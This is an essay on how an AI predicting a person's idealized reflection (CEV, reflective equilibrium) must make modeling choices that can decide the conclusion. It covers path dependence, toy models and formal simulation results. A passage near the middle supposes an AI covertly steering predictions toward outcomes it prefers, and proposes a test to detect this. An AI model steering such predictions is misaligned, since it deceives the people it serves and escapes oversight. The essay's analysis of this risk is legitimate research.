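# How an AI's modeling choices can determine what extrapolated reflection concludes

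## What it means to predict a person's reflection, and where the predictor must choose

Extrapolated reflection is a prediction of what a person would conclude if they reflected under better conditions, which might include more information, more time, or freedom from the anger and self-interest that distort judgment. Several proposals in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want, would have an advanced AI act on people's extrapolated reflection instead of their present requests. The reflection never takes place, so nobody can observe its conclusion. The AI has to predict it with an extrapolation procedure, which is the full set of steps from a person's present judgments to a predicted conclusion. Facts about the person determine part of this procedure, and whatever they leave open is a modeling choice. It is unsettled how much of the conclusion comes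 from the person and how much from the modeling choices. This matters because an AI that preferred one conclusion might be able to reach it through its modeling choices.

### Acting on idealized wishes

The best-known proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), begins with Fred, who has to pick one of two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls the request for box A Fred's decision, and calls what Fred wants in the fuller sense, box B, his volition.

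With boxes, the step from decision to volition is so short that people hardly notice it, but it can be much longer. Yudkowsky goes on to imagine Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what this Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he had any view, and he would give up many of his old beliefs in the process. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

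Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the same idea to everyone at once. The AI works out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further in each other's company, and it acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the central step as predicting what an idealized version of us would want.

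The argument for predicting a person's reflection is that it would be bad to make present wishes permanent. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had built a powerful AI around their own values, later generations would have had to live with the result. A Greek who suspected he might be wrong about some things could not simply tell the machine to do what is right, because a machine needs a question it can compute. "What would we want after reflection?" becomes such a question only once somebody has specified how the reflection goes. Yudkowsky calls this specification the "dynamic" and admits he has filled in little of it. His sketch at one point reads "something complicated". He adds that anyone can attach the label to any process, including one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the waving leaves.

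The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this family of approaches indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of writing them down directly. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to make that reference exact. He believed his was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats, but he also said it was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Under this approach, the AI has to predict the result of a very long human deliberation. An exact prediction may need more computing power than anyone will have, and if the AI approximates, someone has to decide what counts as a good enough approximation.

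Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, applies the idea to existing language models. Leike co-led alignment work at OpenAI at the time but wrote in a personal capacity. The plan starts with contested questions, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions with AI help, and researchers record the deliberations. A language model then learns to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that participant's life and convictions. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds deliberate among themselves, and a final step combines their views into one answer. Leike proposes simulation because a reasonably representative panel of real citizens costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and there are millions of questions to answer.

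Leike presents the plan as a concrete step towards CEV, but with the large reservation that his simulated citizens are meant to represent what people value now. When people change their minds, he would record new deliberations and retrain the model, so the pace of moral progress in the system would depend on the pace among humans. He thought it was technically hard, with the models of 2023, to simulate a person changing their mind during a discussion, which extrapolated reflection requires.

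### Reflective equilibrium

The usual account of how an idealized person reflects comes from John Rawls, who described the method of reflective equilibrium in 1971. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with judgments about cases ("he was wrong to kick the dog"), looks for general principles that would explain them ("causing pain for fun is wrong"), and notices where a principle and a judgment clash. She resolves each clash by dropping either the principle or the judgment, and continues until her judgments and principles fit together.

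In the wide version, which Rawls and many later philosophers favor, she also has to consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and background theories from fields like psychology and economics. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, Brophy (2025) recommends this version as a guide for training language models and stresses that intuitions, principles and theories can each be revised in light of the others. For example, a psychological theory about how wording sways people might count against an intuition, and a firm intuition might count against a principle.

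Rawls doubted that anyone could consider all the principles and arguments that bear on a question. New arguments suggest new variants of a principle, and those variants attract arguments of their own. A predictor faces a further difficulty because every part of the method depends on the person's own judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even the most elegant theory has no effect on the equilibrium until it persuades the person reflecting. A philosopher who applies the method to herself can find out whether an argument persuades her by considering it, but a predictor has to guess at every step whether it would persuade someone else.

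### One prediction from start to finish

Marta, an invented example, is a forty-five-year-old nurse who grew up on a small farm. She eats meat most days, gets furious at people who mistreat dogs, and once told a friend that factory farms are "probably pretty bad". Someone asks an AI what Marta would think about eating animals if she reflected on it for a long time, and the AI has years of her messages to use as evidence.

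The predictor starts with the person's initial judgments and must decide whether to include only those she holds calmly and confidently, as Rawls advised, or also her offhand remark about factory farms.

Next the AI needs a model of how Marta reasons. Suppose the simulated Marta hears the principle that causing serious suffering for a minor pleasure is wrong. She accepts it, thinking of dogs, and then realizes that it also applies to eating bacon. Philosophers who use reflective equilibrium disagree about how much weight her earlier judgments should have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one camp that gives a person's initial commitments a presumption in their favor, and another, which it associates with Michael DePaul, that gives them no priority and lets a person undergo something like a conversion. If the AI builds in the presumption, Marta probably qualifies the principle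 and keeps eating bacon. Without it, she may well give up meat. Her messages offer some guidance because they show how she has changed her mind about smaller things, but they can't show how she would respond to a year of moral philosophy, since she has never had one.

Idealizing the person makes the model harder to build. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred has decided to kill Steve and explains that Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so Yudkowsky would reduce the hatred before extrapolating and leave the killing out of Fred's volition. It is much less clear what to reduce in Marta. Her love of her mother's Sunday roast could be an appetite sustaining a convenient belief, or it could be among the things she values most. A complete scan of her brain might measure the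 attachment very exactly, but it wouldn't settle whether a better Marta would still have it. Leike faced a version of this problem. He wanted simulated people who deliberate more intelligently and keep their values, but he observed that real people's values tend to change when they get more education.

The predictor must also choose the order of the arguments. Marta could start with footage from a slaughterhouse, with a comparison between what a pig and a small child can feel, or with the neighbors of her childhood who treated their animals well and killed them quickly. If the order changes her conclusion, her reflection is path-dependent. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, and since Marta will never hear all ten in real life, it is hard to see which fact about her would single out one order. Some philosophers have proposed a "directed" reflective equilibrium, which offers a sequence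 of cases to work through, but someone still has to choose that sequence. Leike raised the same worry about people new to a subject, who may not even know what to ask. He left open how anyone could help them get started without pushing them onto one track that affects the final decision.

The AI must also choose how to word each argument. "Is it wrong to eat pork?" and "Is it wrong to kill a pig for its flesh?" can be about the same meal. The AI writes both the arguments that the simulated Marta reads and her thoughts in reply. Leike's plan has AI assistants brief the deliberators in the neutral style of Wikipedia, though Leike notes in a footnote that Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral.

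The AI must also choose how long to simulate Marta's reflection, whether for a weekend or a century. If her view is still changing when the simulation ends, the conclusion depends partly on the stopping point.

Finally, the AI has to turn the simulated reflection into an answer, and how it does this can change the result even if Marta's thoughts stay the same. Say the AI runs the reflection a hundred times with small variations, and Marta ends up opposed to eating animals in sixty of the runs. It could report that she would be opposed, because most of the runs ended that way, report a probability of 60 percent, or decline to answer. Yudkowsky names three things that can make an extrapolation too weak to act on. "Spread" is his term for unpredictability in the outcome. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Marta would regret giving up meat and would equally regret not giving it up. "Distance"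 is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the present-day person. In his proposal, all three weaken the case for causing something much more than they weaken the case for preventing something. When spread and muddle get too large, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down, rather than guess. Under that rule, the AI might reach no verdict on Marta from the same hundred runs.

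To predict what a whole population would conclude, the AI must also choose how to combine the individual answers. Leike considers discussion until the participants reach a compromise, ordinary preference voting, and quadratic voting, in which people can put more votes behind the issues they care about most, but each extra vote on an issue uses more of their budget than the last. He warns that a bad method of combining the answers could spoil the whole exercise.

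Even if each of the six choices in Marta's case had only two defensible settings, there would be 64 procedures for answering one question about her, though they might all agree. Yudkowsky recognized in 2004 that different satisfactory starting definitions of volition might converge on the same endpoint or settle into several, each the best by its own standard. He was prepared to accept several endpoints, provided that the world was a nice place to live in. He granted that the programmers' choices would make a huge difference to the future, but said that a bird chirping outside their window might too. His attitude is easier to share when the choices resemble accidents like the bird's chirping than when the AI making them cares which endpoint it reaches.

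### No right answer, a wrong answer, or a chosen one

Suppose the AI reports that Marta would come to reject eating animals, and Marta says she never would. She may be wrong about herself, and that possibility is what made extrapolation attractive. If she is right, the disagreement has several possible explanations, and evidence for one can be useless for judging another.

There may be no single right answer for the AI to find. Even with every fact about Marta, some sensible procedures might conclude that she would become a vegetarian, and others that she would eat free-range pork with a clear conscience. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple equilibria. Evidence for it would show that the same starting point leads to different stable conclusions, whether through formal argument, computer models of the method, or studies of real people whose verdicts change with the order or wording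 of the same material. Agreement among very different procedures would be evidence against it. Brophy gives the standard defense, that people can compare rival equilibria the way scientists compare theories, by their explanatory power, scope, fit with the evidence and simplicity. That would rule out some equilibria. But Marta may not care whether her morals are simple, and weighing simplicity on her behalf would be another modeling choice.

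The predictor may instead be mistaken, but only if there is a fact about what Marta would conclude. There is one if every sensible procedure would lead her to the same conclusion, or if the question specifies the procedure, as in "What would she think after a weekend with these ten arguments, in this order and these words?" The relevant evidence is then how well predictions match outcomes. Of the measures Leike lists for his simulated panels, the closest to what he cares about is whether they reach the same decisions as real panels, which is also the most expensive to measure. *Me, Myself, and $\pi$* (2026) includes a less expensive test, in which a language model predicts its own answers. The model reads an ethical dilemma and, before solving it, predicts what probabilities it will give to two possible actions after reasoning step by step. The prediction can then be checked by having the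 model do that reasoning.

Such checks are possible only because the deliberation is short enough to happen. Nobody will ever run Marta's simulated century for real. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) raises a related objection to CEV: its output is correct only if it matches what humanity would want, so checking it requires solving the whole extrapolation problem. The paper prefers to hold AI systems to a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules. People can already test accuracy and competence against the outside world, which they cannot do with CEV's output.

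Or the predictor may be steering, that is, making modeling choices for the conclusion they lead to. An AI trying to get people to stop eating meat could open with the slaughterhouse footage, give Marta's old judgments no special weight, and end the simulation in a month when she had just given up bacon. Someone could defend each of those choices. Where the facts about Marta leave several answers open, no one could point to an error, and a good record on short, checkable deliberations would not show that the AI wasn't steering the long ones. A one-sided pattern of answers would not prove steering either, because language models absorb stereotypes from their training data, as Leike notes, and a stereotype can bias every prediction in the same direction without any aim.

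Yudkowsky thought a person should never extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, partly because people are too fond of meddling in other lives "for their own good". He had no such rule for AI, though he considered letting a "Last Judge" look at the outcome before it took effect.

Evidence of steering has to be about why the AI made its choices. Researchers would benefit from knowing whether the AI has preferences about the outcome, and whether its choices change with the expected conclusion when the facts about Marta stay the same. For instance, they could give it her file twice, telling it in one trial that opening with the footage tends to produce a vegetarian and in the other that it tends to produce a contented meat-eater. If the AI's reasons for picking an order have nothing to do with the conclusion, it should pick the same order both times.

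## The philosophical argument that the procedure decides the conclusion

An AI with no interest in the outcome would still have to make all the modeling choices in Marta's case. According to one philosophical argument, those choices would decide what it reported:

1. A person's reflection can end in more than one stable place, even if every step along the way is sensible.
2. Where it ends depends on the route, meaning the order in which she meets the arguments and the way she settles each conflict among her judgments.
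3. The facts about the person do not single out one route.
4. Anyone who simulates her reflection has to pick a route.

Therefore, whoever simulates the reflection picks where it ends, at least among the places where it could end.

If every route has Marta giving up factory-farmed meat and the routes differ only on free-range pork, then the predictor's choice of route affects only the conclusion about free-range pork. A predictor could simulate many routes and count their conclusions instead of picking one, but it would still have to choose which routes to include and how much weight to give each.

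### Where the premises come from

R. M. Hare and Peter Singer raised part of this argument in their reviews of Rawls's 1971 book. They objected that his method of reflective equilibrium could lead people who start from different convictions to different and even incompatible equilibria (Beisbart and Brun, 2024, *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*). Path dependence is harder to explain away, because the person, her convictions and the arguments all stay the same and only her route to an equilibrium changes.

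McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium* (2015), doubts that there is a single set of principles he would accept in wide reflective equilibrium, because the order in which he met new arguments could substantially change the result. If so, there is a fact about what he would believe in equilibrium only once the route to it is specified. He thinks it very plausible that the many possible orders would not lead to a single theory, or even to a cluster of similar ones.

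Part of McPherson's support comes from psychologists' finding that people judge some pairs of thought experiments differently depending on which comes first. The rest comes from formal models of how beliefs change, where he says procedures that avoid path dependence typically have other objectionable features. He refers readers to Bonevac (2004), whom Beisbart and Brun cite on a more practical difficulty: a person with limited time has to decide which conflicts among her views to tackle first, without being able to see where all the other orders would have led.

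McPherson concludes in his abstract that a person has no "even minimally determinate" psychology in wide reflective equilibrium. The experiments can't support a conclusion that strong. They concern quick verdicts on a few cases, and a person who spent decades on the arguments could correct her early verdicts.

Another of McPherson's examples suggests why going back might not be enough. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that typical deontological judgments, which condemn certain acts even when they would have the best consequences, are after-the-fact rationalizations. McPherson thinks the argument is unsound but reasonable enough that anyone seeking wide reflective equilibrium must consider it. Anyone who accepts it stops counting those judgments as evidence. If Marta heard such an argument in her first week, she might discard the convictions that would have led her to reject it in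 her tenth year.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, put the point more cautiously in a 2013 comment. Philosophers often use "reflective equilibrium" for a temporary state of coherence that new considerations can upset, while Yudkowsky and others use it for the final state a person reaches after considering every moral argument. Dai observed that nobody knows whether a given person has such a final state. She might reach different ones depending on the order in which she considers the arguments, or never reach one because her views keep changing as she reviews arguments she has already heard. He claimed only that nobody had ruled these possibilities out. Someone who replied to him suggested that there could also be multiple equilibria because some judgments, such as how to address a stranger, are correct only if other people share them.

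A similar problem comes up in the philosophy of well-being. On one influential view, what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. One difficulty is the order in which she gets the information. To compare life in a convent with life as a nightclub singer, she would need to know what each is like from the inside. Suppose she lives one and then the other. If the nightclub comes first, she enters the convent with memories that a nun from a quiet village never had, and she learns what the convent is like for a former singer. If the convent comes first, it distorts her experience of the nightclub. Wiping her memory between lives would help, but she has to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives, and someone has to decide how.

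### A toy case with two arguments

A small invented model helps show when the order of arguments matters. A number represents a person's leaning on some question, positive for yes and negative for no. She starts at 0. Argument P is worth +2 and argument Q is worth −2, but she halves the weight of any argument that goes against her current leaning.

The order in which she hears the two arguments determines her verdict. If she hears P first, she has no leaning for it to go against, so she moves to +2. Q then counts for only −1, and she ends at +1. If she hears Q first, she moves to −2, P then counts for only +1, and she ends at −1.

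Reconsidering the arguments doesn't change her position. If she is at +1 and weighs both from scratch, P agrees with her leaning and counts for +2, while Q goes against it and counts for −1, so the total is +1 again. The same review at −1 gives −1, because Q now counts for −2 and P for +1. Both positions are therefore equilibria.

A person who simply adds the two arguments ends at 0 in either order. Her updates commute, which means that their order does not affect the result. The order of the arguments can decide the conclusion only for someone whose updates do not commute. This can happen in more than one way. For example, old arguments might fade for someone, so that she halves her existing leaning before adding each new argument at full weight. P takes her to +2, which fades to +1, and Q then brings her down to −1.

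| How the person reasons | P, then Q | Q, then P |
|---|---|---|
| Halves arguments against her leaning | +1 | −1 |
| Adds the arguments | 0 | 0 |
| Lets old arguments fade by half | −1 | +1 |

Even if an AI must always present argument P before argument Q, it can still reach a verdict of +1, 0 or −1, depending on how it models the person.

Marta's messages might show whether she resists changing her mind when a friend disagrees, but not whether the AI should preserve that habit or correct it. Halving the weight of opposing arguments looks like a bias that a better Marta would lack, but it also closely resembles the presumption in favor of existing commitments that some philosophers recommend.

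McPherson gives reasons for not simply copying people's habits. Some people firmly endorse the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely, and a sound argument may not change their minds. As a teenager, McPherson rejected a friend's clear explanation of the right answer to a probability puzzle, and lost a little money when the friend goaded him into betting on it. A faithful simulation of the young McPherson would include this stubbornness. Most people would want an idealized version to leave it out, but every such correction moves the simulation further from the person it is supposed to represent.

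The model also suggests a limit on the argument, since changing the order of P and Q is generally less likely to reverse the verdict of someone with a strong leaning. Someone who halves opposing arguments and starts at +3 ends at +4 in either order. If P and Q are equally strong, the order reverses the verdict only for someone who starts at exactly 0. If Q is worth −4, the order can also reverse the verdict of someone who starts at +0.5. That person ends at +0.5 when P comes first and at −0.5 when Q does. But undecided people, whose verdicts the order can most easily reverse, also have the most reason to want their reflection extrapolated.

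### Letting the person choose the procedure

An obvious remedy is to let Marta choose the procedure herself, for example by saying whether she wants her old convictions protected or whose arguments she would like to hear first. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this idea in 2021, in a critique of the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of her would value. That view had been roughly his own best guess.

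On this view, the idealized person's attitudes make something valuable for the actual person. An idealization of Marta therefore can't be checked against an independent answer about her values, the way a judge of the time of day can be checked against the actual time. More information may not settle the matter either. Carlsmith argues that if the facts don't determine how a person should resolve a conflict between two things she values for their own sake, she won't learn how to resolve it by knowing all the facts.

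Carlsmith objects to the suggestion that her present preferences about procedures should decide. She may be as torn about procedures as she is about meat, and her answer might depend on the weather, her breakfast or the books she happened to read. Treating her present answer as final would also mean that she could never be mistaken about it, and people do make such mistakes. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert him too regards the change as brainwashing, but his idealized self would regard it as an insight after reading the book. Knowing in advance how the book would affect him doesn't tell him whether his idealized self should read it.

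The alternative is to use the procedure that Marta would choose after idealization. This is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. Requiring the idealized Marta to approve of the procedure that produced her doesn't help much, because, as Carlsmith points out, a competent brainwasher could produce that approval too. If the simulated Marta is grateful that the AI opened with the slaughterhouse footage, her gratitude is poor evidence that the AI chose well.

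Carlsmith concludes that some of these questions have no existing answer to discover. A person can look at what her various idealized selves would think and then decide how much to defer to them, and by deciding she partly creates who she is. He says he hasn't fully worked this out. If he is right, an AI that settles such a question for Marta does more than predict her answer, because the answer depends on a choice she hasn't made yet.

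### Would ideal reasoners converge?

Path dependence might be a defect of limited minds. The person in the toy case went wrong by discounting whatever she disagreed with, and someone who added up the arguments would not have this problem. Beisbart and Brun grant that ideal agents could explore every order of dealing with their conflicts and pick a path that leads to the best final state. They add that learning that someone else has reached a different equilibrium is a reason to re-examine one's own, which creates pressure towards agreement. A simulated Marta who became a vegetarian could discuss her reasons with one who still ate free-range pork, and one might convince the other.

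But picking the best final state requires a way to rank the final states. Beisbart and Brun accept that the standards for a good moral theory can conflict, so that two positions can tie, and that spelling out the standards in more detail won't remove the ties. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, raises a more basic doubt by drawing on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values and that they often cannot be reconciled or measured on a common scale. Pluralists hold that even one person's values, such as truthfulness and kindness, can conflict irreducibly, with no hidden principle to rank them.

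If pluralism is true, a simulated reflection should treat conflicts between values differently from conflicts between factual beliefs. When two of Marta's beliefs about geography contradict each other, at least one is false, and she should look for the mistake. But when her loyalty to her mother's cooking conflicts with her concern for pigs, there may be no mistake. A procedure that keeps revising her judgments until none conflict might then remove something she was right to value. Marta can still have good reasons to rank one value above another in a particular situation, so pluralism doesn't make every resolution arbitrary. Those reasons depend on context, though, so they don't give an AI a general rule to apply on her behalf. Utilitarians reject pluralism because they think all values reduce to one, which would make convergence a more reasonable hope.

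Convergence may also require a lot of idealization. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This being wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors, for reasons it can't explain to him, and it tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Even if every such being agreed about the mirrors, Carlsmith could reasonably wonder what their agreement had to do with him.

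He allows that reflection might converge, and he expects at least partial agreement. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be fairly sure that doing so would be a mistake. Nobody has shown that careful, well-informed people would diverge on most moral questions. But anyone who relies on ideal reasoners to avoid path dependence concedes that path dependence may affect actual people. The AI then has to build the ideal reasoner and decide which of Marta's habits to remove.

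### Accepting several endpoints

Beisbart and Brun themselves reply that reflective equilibrium never needed to produce a unique answer. They acknowledge that a person with limited time must make some arbitrary choices, and that no general rule could tell her which order is best. They argue that every theory of justification has to allow for this, so it isn't a special problem for reflective equilibrium. In quantum mechanics, for example, several rival theories address the measurement problem, each better than the others by some standards and worse by others. Physicists may be unable to settle on one, and a new theory of justification wouldn't change that.

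This is a good defense of a person who reflects for herself. If Marta becomes a vegetarian after thinking about the question for ten years, it hardly undermines her view that she would still eat pork if she had read different things. Her view can be justified even if she could also have justified another. But if she could have reached either view with equal justification, her reflection gives an AI acting on her behalf no reason to choose one over the other, so the AI needs some other basis for choosing. Beisbart and Brun leave open whether a person should be less confident in her view when she knows another would be equally justified, because the question arises for every theory of justification.

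Some people would go further and say that nothing is lost when procedures diverge, because all the outcomes are equally good. A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that this is plausible only for people whose values are still mostly unformed. A person with firm convictions may lose something she cares about when she defers to a procedure that could as easily have reached a different conclusion. The loss also depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Two versions of Marta who disagree about free-range eggs are easier to accept than two who disagree about whether animals matter at all.

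### Doing without a common target

A more radical reply is to stop looking for what people would conclude after ideal reflection. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that much alignment research is based on the assumption that people in a society share an objective, perhaps a hidden one, and that their disagreements are misunderstandings. They consider CEV the purest version of this idea. In their view, people can disagree fundamentally about values and still live together because laws, courts and social norms keep their conflicts under control, so how well these institutions work matters more than finding a common goal.

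Leibo and colleagues' criticism of CEV is partly unfair. Yudkowsky would have the AI act where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, so he does not need every disagreement to disappear. Their argument is also about groups, and Marta could have a single equilibrium of her own even if she would never agree with her neighbors.

They deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everyone accepts, since communities differ over which kinds of argument they find convincing. People sometimes invent new forms of argument to find things out, and sometimes to defend a conclusion they have already chosen. In both cases, an outsider who can't evaluate the argument sees only that some audience accepts it. This applies to a single person as well. Someone reading the record of Marta's simulated century would often be in the outsider's position, especially if the simulation had made her much cleverer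 than the reader.

Leibo and colleagues accept that reflection may have no single endpoint, and they avoid the problem by not asking AI to find one. They still have to choose a procedure, though. They acknowledge that any shared AI system embeds decisions that some groups will like and others won't. Courts and legislatures also have agendas, voting rules and orders of business, but the people affected can watch these procedures at work and contest them, whereas Marta would have no part in a reflection that an AI simulated for her.

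## Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium

Philosophers who argue that reflection is path-dependent mostly rely on imagining how it would go. A computer can run the reflection instead if someone first turns the method of reflective equilibrium into exact rules. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) wrote such rules in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, and later researchers have built on them. Informal accounts of the method rarely specify how much weight to give a better fit between judgments and principles when it requires a person to give up one of her convictions, but a program needs a number for this.

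### The model step by step

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences from the philosophical literature on trolley cases:

1. A judge must not frame an innocent person and have her executed to stop rioters from killing five hostages.
2. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five.
3. A bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save the five.
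4. A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone else.

Sentence 4 implies sentences 1 and 3, and it contradicts sentence 2. Someone who starts out accepting the first three can't adopt the fourth as her principle without a conflict.

In the model, the sentences a person accepts are her commitments. Her theory is a set of sentences from the same list that serve as her principles. The theory must be consistent. Her commitments can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they may conflict in less obvious ways. The list of sentences and the logical relations among them stay the same throughout.

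The person first holds her commitments fixed and picks the theory that scores best with them. Then she holds that theory fixed and picks the commitments that score best with it. She repeats these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that no step lowers her score and that the process always ends. It can end below the highest possible score, because each step changes only her theory or her commitments, and sometimes she could raise her score only by changing both at once. Of 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95 percent ended at the highest possible score.

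The score comes from what Beisbart and colleagues call the achievement function:

$$Z(C, T \mid C_0) = \alpha_A \, A(C, T) + \alpha_S \, S(T) + \alpha_F \, F(C \mid C_0)$$

C stands for her current commitments, T for her theory and C₀ for her starting commitments. Account (A) measures how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. Systematicity (S) is high when a few principles have many implications. Faithfulness (F) measures how many of her starting commitments survive. Each runs from 0 to 1, and the three weights add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set the weights at 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

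The three measures contain further modeling choices. For account and faithfulness, the program adds up the mismatches, divides by the number of sentences, squares the result and subtracts it from 1. Because of the squaring, a single mismatch lowers the score very little, and each additional one lowers it more. A commitment that the theory does not imply counts as a full mismatch, but an implication that the person has not yet accepted counts as only 0.3 of one. Adding new commitments does not lower the faithfulness score.

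### How the weights pick a winner

Suppose Marta's reflection could end in either of two states. In state X, she keeps eating meat and defends it with a patchwork of principles. State X scores 0.9 on account, 0.5 on systematicity and 1.0 on faithfulness. In state Y, she adopts one broad principle and gives up meat. State Y scores 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on the same measures.

With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, X gets 0.27 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.87, and Y gets 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.20 = 0.68, so Marta keeps eating meat. With weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, X gets 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.67, and Y gets 0.30 + 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.88, so she stops eating it. In this model, the philosophers' disagreement over the presumption in favor of existing judgments is mostly about how large α_F should be.

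The scores for Marta are invented, but weights that Freivogel used can reverse the trolley example in the same way. His main weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. With these, the person adopts sentence 4 as her only principle and decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley after all. To check his general results, Freivogel also ran simulations with weights of 0.46, 0.10 and 0.44. Applying the published formulas to the trolley example with those weights, the person keeps all three of her original judgments, treats each as a separate principle, and rejects sentence 4.

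| Where she ends | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score at 0.55 / 0.35 / 0.10 | Score at 0.46 / 0.10 / 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts sentence 4, condemns diverting the trolley | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
| Keeps her three judgments, rejects sentence 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |

In each case she has made no mistake and has reached a full equilibrium under that case's weights, which means that no other state scores higher and that her commitments are exactly what her theory implies.

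Beisbart and colleagues leave open who should set the weights. The method itself might require particular values, which researchers could find by looking for the ones that give the most plausible results. The weights might instead depend on the topic, or each person might be free to set her own, though they warn that the method could then seem quite arbitrary. Freivogel chose his main weights by searching for values that often produced full equilibria, a criterion unrelated to which moral view results. But a predictor that chose weights because their results looked plausible would rely on its own sense of what Marta ought to conclude.

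The weights don't always affect the result. Beisbart and colleagues found that their four worked examples came out the same across a region of weights around the default. They also proved that if several weightings give the same best states, every weighting between them does too, so checking whether the result holds across a range of weights only requires testing the corners of that range.

### Several endpoints from one starting point

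Freivogel mainly asked how often the model gives a single answer. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and paired each with two random sets of starting commitments, which made 26,000 setups. Of these, 13,621 reached at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of those, or 77 percent, reached exactly one. The other 23 percent reached two or more from the same starting commitments, arguments and weights.

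The model allows very little path dependence. Simulated people have access to every sentence and argument from the start, so they don't encounter the arguments in any order. Freivogel notes that the only path dependence comes from ties, which the program breaks at random. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, a person has five judgments and two principles to choose from, and each principle implies three of the judgments and contradicts one. The principles score equally well, so the program picks one at random. A predictor that preferred one of them could choose it without lowering the score.

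Exact ties may be less common among real people. The model counts every commitment equally, so Marta's certainty about cruelty to dogs would weigh no more than a passing opinion about eggs. Beisbart and colleagues left out strength of conviction to limit the number of free parameters, and including it would break many ties. But Freivogel thinks that more than a hundred elements, the number involved in one detailed application of reflective equilibrium to the justification of a precautionary principle, would produce many more ties than seven do.

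The 77 percent also leaves out the 12,379 setups that never reached a full equilibrium. Freivogel excludes them because a failed equilibrium is weak evidence against the method. That is reasonable for testing whether reflective equilibrium justifies beliefs, but a predictor that has to answer a question about Marta can't exclude her because her simulation didn't reach a full equilibrium.

People with different starting points usually reached different endpoints, though reflection brought them closer. Freivogel looked at 2,444 pairs in which each person had exactly one full equilibrium, and the two people had the same one in 27 percent of the pairs. Across a larger set of pairs, the share whose views were logically compatible rose from 7 percent before reflection to 31 percent after. But 17 percent of the pairs that started out compatible ended up incompatible.

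He also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of logical relations, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions. The typical set led to only 22 different endpoints, so most positions can't survive reflection. Yet for every sentence in every set, some starting position led to accepting it and another led to rejecting it. In only 8 of 30,879 cases, the endpoints reached from a single starting position included every sentence and also its negation. But this test is very demanding, since Marta's reflection would be indeterminate about meat if just one sentence were accepted at some endpoints and rejected at others.

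The amount of agreement depended on the weights. With 0.55 on systematicity, the share of compatible pairs rose from 18 to 57 percent. With 0.10 on systematicity and 0.44 on faithfulness, it rose only from 13 to 23 percent, and the typical number of endpoints was 55 instead of 16. Freivogel attributes the increase in agreement to systematicity, which restricts people to theories that are simple and have many implications. An AI carrying out CEV could therefore find more agreement among the same people by giving them all a stronger preference for simple theories.

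Neither Freivogel nor Beisbart and colleagues report how often a person's endpoint changes when only the weights change, which would be the best measure of a predictor's influence. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, ran a broader set of simulations of the original model and three variants. They found that the results depended crucially on details such as the weights and the number of sentences, and declined to draw a general conclusion about which variant performs best. They also discuss shortcomings of the original measure of systematicity and propose replacements. The original measure gives a perfect score to any theory with a single principle, however little follows from it.

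### Agents who meet cases one at a time

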